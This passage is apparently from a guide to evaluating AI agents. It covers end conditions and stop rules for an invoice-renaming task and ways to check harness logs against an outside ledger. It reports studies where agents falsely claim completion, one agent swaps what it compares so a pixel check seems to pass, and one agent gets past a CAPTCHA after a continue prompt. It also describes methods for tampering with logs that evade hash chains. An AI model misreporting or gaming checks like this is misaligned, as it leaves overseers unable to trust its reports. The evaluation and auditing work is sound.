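STAGE-Claw tests each task before using it. One AI agent writes the task, instructions for building its environment, the expected result and a checking program. A second agent builds the environment twice from scratch and compares snapshots to make sure both builds start in the same state. It also checks that the task is complete and hard enough, and that a program can score it objectively. Tasks that score 80 or less out of 100 go back for repair, and the accepted tasks needed an average of 2.67 repairs. Three human reviewers then examined 46 tasks and kept 40.

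The snapshots record some kinds of data in more detail than others. For files, they include a fingerprint of the contents. For notes and reminders, the published method records only titles or names, and for email it counts messages under certain labels. If a note's text changed but its title didn't, the two snapshots would match. The checking agent also doesn't attempt the task, so this stage can't prove that a correct run would pass.

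BizAgentBench has a stronger test for this. Zhao and colleagues derive the conditions from the customer's aims and the business rules, then complete a reference run for each task and confirm that it passes. A passing run shows that all the conditions can be met together, so this check would catch the impossible delivery rule. They also run other valid solutions, which should pass, and deliberate violations, which should fail. One violation dips below the required cash reserve and later restores it.

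An author with one small task can test the conditions the same way, on paper or in a copy of the folder, by trying a correct run, a correct run done differently, one violation of each rule and a run that does nothing. The author can revise the conditions at this stage, as Huang and colleagues did after looking at trial outputs, but not after seeing the run being judged.

### End conditions for the twelve invoices

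The firm first adds a sentence to its request: "If two invoices would get the same name, keep both and add an ending that tells them apart." Without this sentence, an agent could reasonably stop and ask, and the end conditions would have to allow for that.

Before the run, the firm puts the 12 scans in the folder, confirms that no two have identical contents, and stores a fingerprint of every file the agent can change. A person also lists the date, supplier and number on each scan, and the agent doesn't see this list.

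| Part | Condition | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The folder holds exactly 12 files, and each original content appears once | Fingerprints before and after |
| Goal | Each name gives that invoice's date, supplier and number; where two invoices agree on all three, any further ending is allowed | File names, fingerprints and the person's list |
| Goal | The accountant receives an email listing each of the 12 final names once, in any order | The delivered email and the final folder |
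| Process | At every moment, each original content exists in the invoice folder or the agent's working folder | File events, including renamings |
| Process | No email leaves before the last renaming | Times in the mail server's log and the file events |
| Protection | No other file changes, apart from the agent's working folder, system logs and the mail program's own records | Fingerprints before and after |
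| Protection | The agent sends at most one email, to the accountant alone, and uploads nothing | The mail server's log and network traffic |

The harness has to send the invoices' text or images to the model's provider, so the last condition exempts that traffic. The checking program reads the folder as soon as the run stops, before anyone else opens it, and checks the mail server's log an hour later. If the email is still waiting to be delivered then, the goal is unmet, though sending it may have been a good decision.

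Four possible outcomes show how the conditions work:

| Outcome | Goal | Process | Protection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original run: 11 files, and an email with one name twice | Fails | Fails | Holds | Failure |
| Both Brandt invoices survive, with their amounts added to the names, and the email is correct | Holds | Holds | Holds | Success |
| The script overwrites a scan; the agent notices, restores it from the firm's backup drive and sends a correct email | Holds | Fails | Holds | Failure |
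| The invoices and email are correct, but the agent also deletes an old scan from a neighboring folder | Holds | Holds | Fails | Failure |

A carelessly written checker would reject the second outcome. If its list of correct names had endings like 1047_1 and 1047_2, the agent's names would fail because they end in the amounts, just as a correct fix fails when it doesn't use the name get_annotation. A checker that only tests whether every name has the form date, supplier, number would do worse, because it would reject this outcome for the added amounts but accept the original run despite the lost scan.

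The verdict on the third outcome is debatable, because the firm ends up with everything it wanted. The rule exists because the next folder may have no backup. A firm that cares only about the result can drop the rule before the run. If it keeps the rule, it should report the three parts separately, so readers can see that no invoice was missing at the end.

An agent that does nothing would leave the contents of all 12 files intact and break no process or protection rule. It would still fail, because the files would have their old names and the accountant would not have received an email.

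## Deciding when a run stops and what the stop means

The end conditions describe how the invoice folder and the accountant's mailbox must look after the run stops, but they don't stop it. A harness usually can't tell when the job is finished, so the run continues until the agent says it is done, something breaks, or the allotted steps, time or money run out. A stop rule is the written list of what may halt a run.

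A single pass-or-fail score merges three events: the environment reaches the goal, the agent makes a completion claim (a statement that the task is done), and something stops the run. Any of these can happen without the others.

| Ending | Goal reached? | Agent's last word | What halted the run | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done and reported | Yes | "Done" | The agent's report | 12 files, a correct email and an accurate closing message |
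| Done but unreported | Yes | None | A limit | Everything is right, but the agent keeps listing the folder until its steps run out |
| Reported but not done | No | "Done" | The agent's report | The original run, with 11 files |
| Not done, and reported as such | No | "I couldn't finish" | The agent's report | One scan is unreadable, and the agent says so |
| Cut off by a limit | No | None | A limit | Seven files have new names when the time runs out |
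| Ended by a fault in the harness | Either | None, or a message that got lost | A crash or lost connection | The harness crashes just after the email leaves |

A check of the final state alone passes the first two endings. A score that also requires a correct report passes only the first.

### A termination contract

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, wrote a stop rule that keeps these events apart. Their agents control a simulated household robot through first-person camera images, in 1,000 short episodes with tasks such as turning on a lamp. Under their "termination contract", an episode can end in three ways:

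- The agent calls a tool named "report" with a status and a short reason. The status is usually success or fail, but if the task is to find out an object's state, it must be on, off, open or closed.
- The agent uses up its step budget without reporting. The budget is 5 steps for clicking on a visible object and 40 for tasks with an obstacle in the way.
- The agent makes too many invalid actions, such as malformed calls. The limit is between 2 and 12, depending on the task.

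The software never reports on the agent's behalf, and the episode doesn't end when the agent reaches the goal. The agent also gets no confirmation that an action worked, because it could then report correctly just by repeating that confirmation.

Each episode τ gets two scores, each either 0 or 1. W(τ) is 1 if the final state meets the goal. B(τ) is 1 if W(τ) is 1, the last action was a report, and the report matches the final state. Averaged over all episodes, W − B is the share in which the agent met the goal but didn't end with a correct report.

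Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it continued until it ran out of steps, mostly by moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 4 episodes.

Correct reports came on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the model reached the goal. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents either stop promptly or miss the moment altogether. The step budgets weaken this conclusion a little, because they cut off any report that would have come later. In the clicking task, which had a budget of 5 steps, InternVL clicked the right object in 79.2% of episodes but correctly reported it in only 16.0%. A larger budget might have narrowed that gap.

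Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. A small gap between W and B doesn't prove good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only 4.1 points, but it reached the goal so rarely (25.2%) that it had few successes to leave unreported.

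Many office agents have looser rules for stopping. In the Codex loop described earlier, any message without a tool call ends the run, so a question, a refusal and a claim of success all end it in the same way. A run can also end this way by accident. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from the model Kimi K2.7 that included a next action in the reasoning but had no tool call and no text for the user. This happened in 40.5% of 400 attempts with the Pi harness and in none with another harness, OpenCode. An explicit finishing tool prevents the harness from treating an empty response as a finish.

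### How often completion claims are false

Four studies compared what agents claimed with what they had done. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot and asked them at the end whether they had succeeded. In both of these studies, a hidden check determined whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent never saw the result.

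The other two concern computer work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read all 45 failed runs of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents.

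| Study | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | All completion claims | False: 26.0% for Claude Code, 21.8% for Codex |
| Bai and colleagues | All failed episodes | Ended in a completion claim: 82.1% for Claude Code, 70.9% for Codex |
| Lyu and colleagues | All failed attempts | Claimed success: 3 of 20 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, 13 of 38 for Claude Opus 5 in the study's own harness, 11 of 41 for Opus 5 in Claude Code |
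| Li and colleagues | 45 failed tasks | 35 ended in a report that every requirement had been verified |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | 162 contained at least one false or unsupported claim of any kind |

The first two rows describe the same episodes. In every 100 episodes, Claude Code failed about 30 times and claimed completion about 95 times, and about 25 of those claims were false. Roughly one in four completion claims is therefore false, but when the agent fails, it claims completion about four times in five.

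In the results from Lyu and colleagues, 3 of Astra's 57 claims of success were false, compared with 13 of 49 for Opus 5 in the study's harness and 11 of 41 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Agents reported failure in only 2 of the 126 attempts that had succeeded.

The 35 reports in the Terminal-Bench study all come from failed tasks, so 35 in 45 isn't the share of Kimi's reports that are false. The same pairing also passed 18 tasks. If all of those runs ended with the same claim, 35 of 53 such claims would be false, so the false share is at least about two thirds, assuming the grader was right. In three of the 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its own test, and the grader later failed the work on that point.

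The figure from Yang and colleagues covers miscounted files and wrong technical explanations as well as completion. They also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, and 235 of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Users had caught all of these claims, so they may not be typical of the ones users miss.

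Agents often have the evidence they need to recognize a failure. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model only the final images the agent had already received. The fresh model recognized the failure in 70.2% of the cases where Claude Code had wrongly claimed completion, and in 80.9% of those where Codex had. The agents usually had not looked at the scene again before claiming completion, much as the invoice agent reported success without listing the folder again.

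Checking single actions hardly changed the number of times the agent falsely claimed completion. In sets of 60 episodes, it claimed completion in 87.5% of failures without such checks, 81.2% when the software reported failed grasps and placements, and 75.0% when the software also tried to correct them. Given the success rates, these percentages correspond to 14 of 16 failures, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20.

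### Setting the limits

A limit keeps an unproductive run from spending money indefinitely, and the savings can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked on bug fixes in the Pi harness, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Almost all the tokens the model used in Pi went to failed attempts.

A long run can still succeed. On Terminal-Bench 4, solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 17 of the 20 pairings of model and harness that Li and colleagues compared. On ALE-CLI, a set of professional workflows, this was true in only 1 of 21. A limit that mostly stops runs that would fail anyway on one set of tasks could therefore cut off many successful runs on another.

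Steps, time and cost also measure different things:

- **Steps** depend on how much the agent can do in one. Bai and colleagues report that Claude Code needed a median of 30 model replies when each could command one action per arm, and 12 when each could contain a program. A limit of 20 replies would cut off at least half of the first group and at most half of the second.
- **Time** depends on the clock. Bai and colleagues charge a fixed 8 seconds for every reply while objects keep moving. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, tested their strongest agent in a simulator that pauses while the model computes, so slow replies cost it nothing. On an office computer the real clock runs, and a slow provider can use up the agent's time.
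- **Cost** depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra averaged $4.66 per Terminal-Bench 4 task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also scored lower. A cap of $10 would probably stop far more runs in the second.

The practical way to choose a limit is to make a few trial runs with generous limits, see how much the successful runs use, and set the limit well above the highest use, with room for the agent to check the result and report it. None of these studies ran the same tasks under tight and loose limits, so how much a tight limit lowers scores is unknown. A tight limit can lower scores by stopping a run before the agent reaches the goal or, if the score requires a report, after the agent reaches the goal but before it reports. Lyu and colleagues counted four Opus 5 attempts as successes although a limit had stopped them before the agent made any claim, but all four would have scored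 zero under the termination contract of Chen and colleagues.

A time limit on a single command can give the agent information instead of ending the run. In an example from Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so the run hung until it reached its 40-minute limit and scored zero. In openJiuwen, the same mistake caused a timeout after 300 seconds. The model worked out that its script never closed the editor, found that the output image already existed, checked it and finished successfully after 11 minutes.

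Rules for stopping agents that seem stuck need similar care. The OpenHands harness ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failing action. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 was sending an edit request without the new text. In one of these runs, it had completed its design and sent the same malformed edit four times when the harness ended the run, before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. Li and colleagues recommend returning such errors in a form the model can use and warning the model before ending the run.

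### What a forced stop hides

When a limit ends a run, nobody learns whether the agent thought it had finished. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 left no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended at a limit. It could therefore have made false claims in only five attempts.

Forced stops can distort comparisons too. Among failed attempts where Opus 5 gave a verdict, it falsely claimed success 48% of the time both in the study's own harness (13 of 27) and in Claude Code (11 of 23). Limits cut off another 11 failed attempts in the study's harness and 18 in Claude Code before the agent gave a verdict. Counting those attempts lowers the rates to 34% and 27%, which makes the model seem more honest in Claude Code.

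After a run hits a limit, the harness could disable all tools and ask the agent for one more message. The answer would be useful, but the log should mark it as prompted, because the agent hadn't decided to stop. If the agent says nothing, the log should record that as a missing claim, never as an admission of failure.

### Valid failures and invalid runs

Some runs are weak evidence about the agent because the test itself broke down. Zhang and colleagues call a run clean if it ended normally (N = 1) and left a final state the grader could read (V = 1). The valid completion rate is the share of all attempts that were clean, or the average of U = N × V. A clean run with the wrong result is a valid failure. An invalid run either ended abnormally or ended normally without leaving a final state the grader could read.

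Validity and success are easy to confuse. On ClawMark, a set of office workflows lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 made 400 attempts each in Codex CLI and DeepAgents. Every Codex CLI run was clean, but the average score was 11.96 out of 100. Only 53.25% of the DeepAgents runs were clean, but the average score was 58.65.

If S is the score of an attempt, the average splits into two parts:

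mean(S) = mean(U × S) + mean((1 − U) × S)

The second part is credit from invalid runs, which can change a ranking. On a set of 45 bug fixes, the model MiniMax M3 scored 31.11 in DeepAgents and 30.56 in Codex CLI. When only credit from clean runs is counted, DeepAgents falls to 25.56 and Codex CLI stays at 30.56.

Excluding invalid runs from the average can greatly inflate a system's score. MiniMax in Codex CLI scored 36.44 on AgentSkillOS, which tests whether agents choose suitable skills and deliver finished files, but its clean runs, only a little over a third of the total, averaged about 95.

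Lyu and colleagues excluded documented infrastructure failures. Li and colleagues reran tasks affected by such failures, counted the last run, and gave zero if that run had no valid outcome. Either policy is reasonable if the evaluator publishes the number of invalid runs and chooses the policy before seeing the scores, since choosing afterward would let them rerun failures and keep any that succeed by luck.

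OpenCode timed out in 48 of 400 ClawMark attempts and had a valid completion rate of exactly 88%, so Zhang and colleagues appear to count timeouts as invalid. Separating timeouts from crashes seems better for judging an agent's decisions. An agent that spends its whole budget rereading the same invoice has made bad choices, and the log records them. If the provider's server fails, the agent didn't cause the run to end, but a judge can still assess its earlier steps.

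The cause of a stop isn't always clear. In the study by Li and colleagues, 34 Pi runs hung on a final command that never returned. The model could have set a time limit on the command, and the harness could have had a default one. The log should record that neither limit was set and leave the judge to assign blame.

### Telling the agent the criteria

The best argument for giving an agent the success criteria is that it will otherwise make up its own. Li and colleagues describe a task of designing a game-console chip whose video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel. Kimi K3 in openJiuwen had no copy of the reference, so it built its own model of the console. It then compared frame 60 from that model with frame 40 from the chip, found no differences and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

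The harness prompted the agent to check again, but this didn't help. The agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The harness sent this prompt in 54 of the 63 tasks, and the prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that the researchers read. They recommend giving agents checkable criteria where the task permits, but they haven't tested whether this reduces false claims.

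The risk is that the agent meets the conditions without doing the job. In the chip task, the mismatch fell to zero because the agent changed what it was comparing, and an agent that knows the grader's exact measure might find a similar way to satisfy it. If the invoice firm's only condition were that the folder must hold 12 files, an agent that had overwritten a scan could copy another file to bring the count back to 12. The firm's real conditions prevent this by requiring each original file's contents to appear exactly once. When the conditions are good, meeting them is the same as doing the job, so the risk comes mainly from conditions that leave out something the user cares about.

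The firm should therefore tell the agent every condition in words, including what must not change. An evaluation of whether agents infer needs that users leave unstated is an exception, because stating those needs would leave the agent nothing to infer. The firm should withhold the checking program and the list of correct dates, suppliers and numbers, since an agent with that list could name the files without reading the invoices carefully. It should also withhold the verdict until the run has stopped, or the agent's claim that it finished will only repeat the verdict.

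### A stop rule for the twelve invoices

A careful run needs about 17 tool calls: a listing of the folder, 12 readings, the script, a second listing, the email and a closing report. The firm could start with this rule and adjust the numbers after a few trial runs:

1. The agent ends the run by calling a tool named "finish" with the status "done", "not done" or "needs a person", and the number of files it last counted in the folder. If it sends a message without a tool call, the harness asks it to continue or call the tool.
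2. The run may use 50 tool calls, 30 minutes and $5. The harness warns the agent when 10 calls or 5 minutes remain.
3. Each command may take 60 seconds. The harness returns a timeout to the agent as an error.
4. The harness also returns malformed calls as errors, and stops the run after five in a row.
5. The harness checks the overall limits only between tool calls, so they can't interrupt the script halfway through the renaming. After any stop, it ends programs that the agent left running. The checking program then reads the folder, whatever caused the stop.

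The file count makes a careless claim easier to spot. The original agent could have copied "12" from its script's output, but the log would have no file listing to support that number.

When a run's status is "needs a person", the harness must stop it without prompting the model to continue. In a shopping task that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The openJiuwen harness twice sent its standard message, "Continue working on the original task", and the model then transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and earned full marks. Most firms would probably prefer that the run stop at the CAPTCHA, even with a score of zero.

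Every stop should leave an entry with the time, the last completed action, and the calls, minutes and money used. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of stop.

| Kind of stop | What else the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| The agent reports "done" | The full finish call, including the file count |
| The agent reports "not done" or "needs a person" | Its reason or question, and any automatic message that told it to continue |
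| A limit on calls, time or cost | Which limit, its value, any command that had timed out, and "no completion claim" |
| Too many malformed calls | Each rejected call and the exact error returned to the agent |
| A fault in the harness or at the provider | The error, the component that failed, any action still in progress, and whether somebody reran the task |
| A person halts the run | Who did it and why |

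A harness that has crashed can't log its own crash, so a separate program that starts the harness and watches it should write that entry. Otherwise the log will end after the last tool call.

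## Checking that the record is complete and true

If a harness crashes, its log breaks off and is visibly incomplete, but a log can also look complete while missing an entry from the middle. SWE-agent, a widely used open-source harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but the log it saves contains neither the reply nor the rejection.

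Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found gaps in SWE-agent's logs by keeping a separate record of what passed between SWE-agent and the model. They ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model. The logs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, and 19 of the 28 runs had at least one gap. For 21 of the missing calls, the model had sent several calls in one reply, and for 14 it had used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

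A gap like this could change the verdict on the invoice run. Suppose the model had sent the renaming script and a request for a new folder listing in the same reply. A harness that worked like SWE-agent would reject both, and the model might then send only the script. A judge reading the log would conclude that the agent never tried to check the folder, although the rejected reply included a request to do so.

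Nobody can find such a gap from the log alone, and the harness usually writes the only log. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 harnesses, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Pi, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Only three of the 16 keep an append-only audit log, and one of those also has a checksum that the harness computes itself.

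Language models did this search and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 harnesses and also found no record that an outsider could check. No person rechecked this finding, and the search left out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code. The finding covers only the software's default behavior, and an operator can add an outside record to any of these harnesses.

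### What a seal protects

A hash chain, as described earlier, ties each entry to the fingerprint of the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, i, entry_i)

Here H is the fingerprint function and i is the entry's number. If someone later changes "12 renamed" to "11 renamed", the entry no longer matches h_i. If they then recompute h_i, it no longer matches h_{i+1}, and so on to the end of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this old technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

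Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every fingerprint from that point on, and the altered chain will then pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions from a separate machine, therefore lets the operator store the latest fingerprint in outside storage that accepts only additions. An auditor can compare the stored fingerprint with the log, but this works only if the operator can't also replace the stored copy. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log kept entirely within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

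An auditor can also verify a chain after some of the content has been deleted. In aiAuthZ, the operator can erase old message contents for privacy and keep their fingerprints. The auditor can then confirm that the system allowed an email, but can't read it.

A signature computed with a secret key shows that someone with the key produced the entries. But a harness that records "11 renamed" when the script printed "12 renamed" signs or chains the false line like any other. If it skips an entry, as with the extra email in the March case, the chain has no visible gap.

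In the experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify even when the log is false. They added a hash chain to the harness aider, then made aider write a false log while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left a reply from the model out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

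*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because it protects only the events that reach it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the harness sign a receipt for every tool call, using a key that the model doesn't have. This catches a model that reports a search it never ran, but it wouldn't catch SWE-agent's gaps, because the harness issues receipts only for calls it carries out.

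### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice that a log is wrong. They gave five harnesses (aider, Cline, OpenCode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) 14 small coding tasks. Eight recreated failures from real production software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for at most seven minutes, which gave 140 runs. The researchers repeated these with DeepSeek V4 Pro and added 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

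The readers were three language models and several panels of human volunteers. For each run, a reader received the harness's log, along with the failing test's output before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which the researchers had recorded themselves.

On the 140 Sonnet runs, Sonnet 5 named the fault in the code in 91% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When given only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. These percentages depend on who grades the answers. Sonnet 5's 91% is the majority verdict of three grading models, which individually gave it 72%, 91% and 97%. Five people who each read one log per task named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks by majority vote.

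The logs are useful for diagnosis, but less essential than these figures suggest. Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs when given only the researchers' two items, and in 86% when an outside recording of the run replaced the harness's log.

The model readers also had to quote the passages that supported their answers and mark whether each answer rested on something other than the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues call such evidence corroborated. They then used a fixed rule to look up every quotation and identify who had written it. In a separate test, the readers had to classify a log as altered or unaltered. For this test, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy.

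| Reader | Evidence it called corroborated | Corroborated under the rule | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even under a generous rule that counted any tool result the harness had filed. Depending on the model, 4% to 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material. Five people checked the rule on 100 quotations and agreed with it on 82. Where they disagreed with it about how much credit a quotation deserved, they gave less in seven cases and more in one, so correcting the rule would probably widen the gap.

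The detection rates are too low for routine use. Suppose 10 logs in every 100 are altered. At the measured rates, Sonnet would correctly flag about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 90, so about half its warnings would be wrong. Gemini would catch 8 or 9 but raise about 38 false alarms. The researchers refined their alterations until Sonnet could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both copies, so these rates apply to careful tampering, and cruder changes would be easier to notice.

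The question put to the reader also matters. When asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted aider's invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, but it flagged all 14 when asked whether the log was faithful. A suspicious reader can notice that the paragraph reported a test run while the log contained no output from one. An omission leaves less to notice, and Sonnet called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs.

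### Keeping a second record and comparing it

Whatever a harness puts in its log, it has to call the model and act on the machine. Dai and colleagues record both from outside:

1. A program between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. The sandbox, which is the closed-off environment where the agent works, records every process that starts and every file that changes.
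3. Both sets of entries go into a ledger that the harness can't edit. The entries form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest fingerprint.
4. Another program copies the harness's log as it grows, so a later edit to the log will show.
5. After the run, a program divides the log into units (a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result) and looks for each unit in the ledger. It also looks for each of the ledger's units in the log.

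The harness left out any unit that is only in the ledger, and it added or changed any unit that is only in the log. Zhao notes that financial auditors test the same two properties, which they call completeness and occurrence. The system recorders described earlier also work from outside the harness, but they don't compare their records with the harness's log.

A program makes the comparison because readers gained little from the ledger. On the Sonnet runs, adding it changed how often they named the fault by at most about two percentage points, though nobody asked them to use it to look for alterations. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format, and it delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, but the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewrite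 of a log file.

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison on logs that they had altered themselves.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Sonnet runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, each log read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after later exemptions |
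| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 rows are closest to an auditor's situation, because an auditor has one log and no original to compare it with. The program flagged every one of 199 unaltered logs when the researchers compared them with the ledgers of different runs. This rules out the possibility that there were no false alarms only because the rules were too loose to flag anything.

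A harness may legitimately write text that never passes to or from the model, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered DeepSeek logs. In most of these, the cause was the last tool result, which the harness had logged but not sent to the model before the run ended, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic didn't include it. Dai and colleagues had exempted this case for Cline and extended the exemption to two more formats after reading the logs. The figure of 1 in 115 therefore makes the program look more accurate than it is. The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run.

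Exemptions can also let altered records through. Among the GPT-5.5 runs, the program missed a log in which the researchers had changed FAILED to PASSED in the last tool result, because that part was exempt from the check. This matters most when a limit stops a run just after a command returns.

The program also did less well on SWE-agent's own gaps than on the planted alterations. It flagged 15 of the 19 GPT-5.5 logs that were missing a call, because its thresholds, also fixed in advance, excluded the other four. The table doesn't count those 15 as false alarms because the gaps were real. The last row also depends on a correction. The researchers' registered scoring script couldn't read OpenCode's exported database properly and found five fewer alterations, or 47 of 56.

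The researchers also had a language model try to defeat the comparison. They gave it the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and it tried to add one falsehood to each of 100 logs without detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed the other 35, which repeated something genuine from the same log, because it checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter rule, in which most ledger entries can account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline logs.

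### When the harness gives the model a false result

The log and the ledger can agree and both be false. In 14 runs with mini-SWE-agent, Dai and colleagues added code that could change a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The model received the false result, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained it too.

The recording of the machine exposed the change. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is normally zero for success. The sandbox had recorded a failing exit code for the test program. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to falsify, and a check of the exit codes flagged all 11. It flagged none of 14 ordinary runs.

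In two of the 14 runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Sonnet correctly marked both faults as unfixed when it had only the harness's log, but marked them as fixed when it also had the ledger. The ledger showed that the model had received a passing result, which Sonnet took as confirmation that the test had passed. An agent that stops working after such a result has made a reasonable choice, given its context. A judge who doesn't check the machine might blame the agent for a false report that the harness caused.

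An exit code contains very little information, however. The invoice script would return zero because every renaming succeeded. If the harness had changed "12 renamed" to something else before the model read it, the exit code would not show the change.

### Who controls the second record

The method assumes that the sandbox's operator is honest, because an operator who controls both the log and the ledger could rewrite them to match. The best protection is a copy held by someone else. The model's provider had stored all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. On Cline and OpenCode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all of those matched. A firm that wants to rely on the provider's copies should find out in advance which calls the provider stores and for how long.

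These copies cover only the model traffic. In the invoice run, they could confirm what the model had read and requested, but not what happened in the folder.

The evidence for the method itself comes from one research group, which built the sandbox, planted the alterations and wrote the checks. The group registered its predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, which makes the results more credible, but other groups still need to repeat the tests. No run lasted more than seven minutes. In longer runs, the harness is more likely to shorten the context, which would probably create more legitimate differences between the log and the ledger, and so more exemptions.

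### Does an honest team need this?

A team that evaluates its own agent can reasonably object to these checks. The team has no motive to falsify its logs, controls the machine, and can rerun anything that looks odd. A second record means another system to maintain and another copy of data that may be private.

The SWE-agent gaps are the best reply to the objection, because they involved no dishonesty. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with the ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent, two from aider, and none from Cline, OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a team whose harness has already passed such a comparison.

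The result can change when a team switches models. In the comparison, SWE-agent's logs were misleading in 4 of 28 runs with Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5, largely because some models send several calls at once more often than others. The difference could also bias an evaluation that compares models, because the logs would omit more of one model's attempts than another's.

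An honest team probably doesn't need to check every run against a second record. It can do this for a few trial runs of each combination of harness version and model, fix or note the gaps, and then rely on the ordinary log. It could also log more inside the harness. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that records the harness's own function calls, return values and errors, and such a monitor would probably have recorded SWE-agent's rejections. Outsiders would still have to trust the team, so these methods are useful for finding bugs but not for settling a dispute.

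The case for a permanent second record is much stronger when someone outside the team has to rely on the result, such as a buyer, a regulator or a customer whose booking the agent changed.

### A routine before judging

1. **List the writers.** For each record, note who wrote it and who could have changed it since. Treat the harness's log and anything computed from it as one source.
2. **Verify the seals.** Recompute the hash chain and compare the latest fingerprint with a copy that somebody else holds. If nobody else has one, the operator could have rewritten the whole log.
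3. **Look for gaps inside the log.** Every tool call should have a result, an error or a rejection, and every action that the agent reports should have a tool call. Compare the number of model calls with the provider's count, if the provider gives one.
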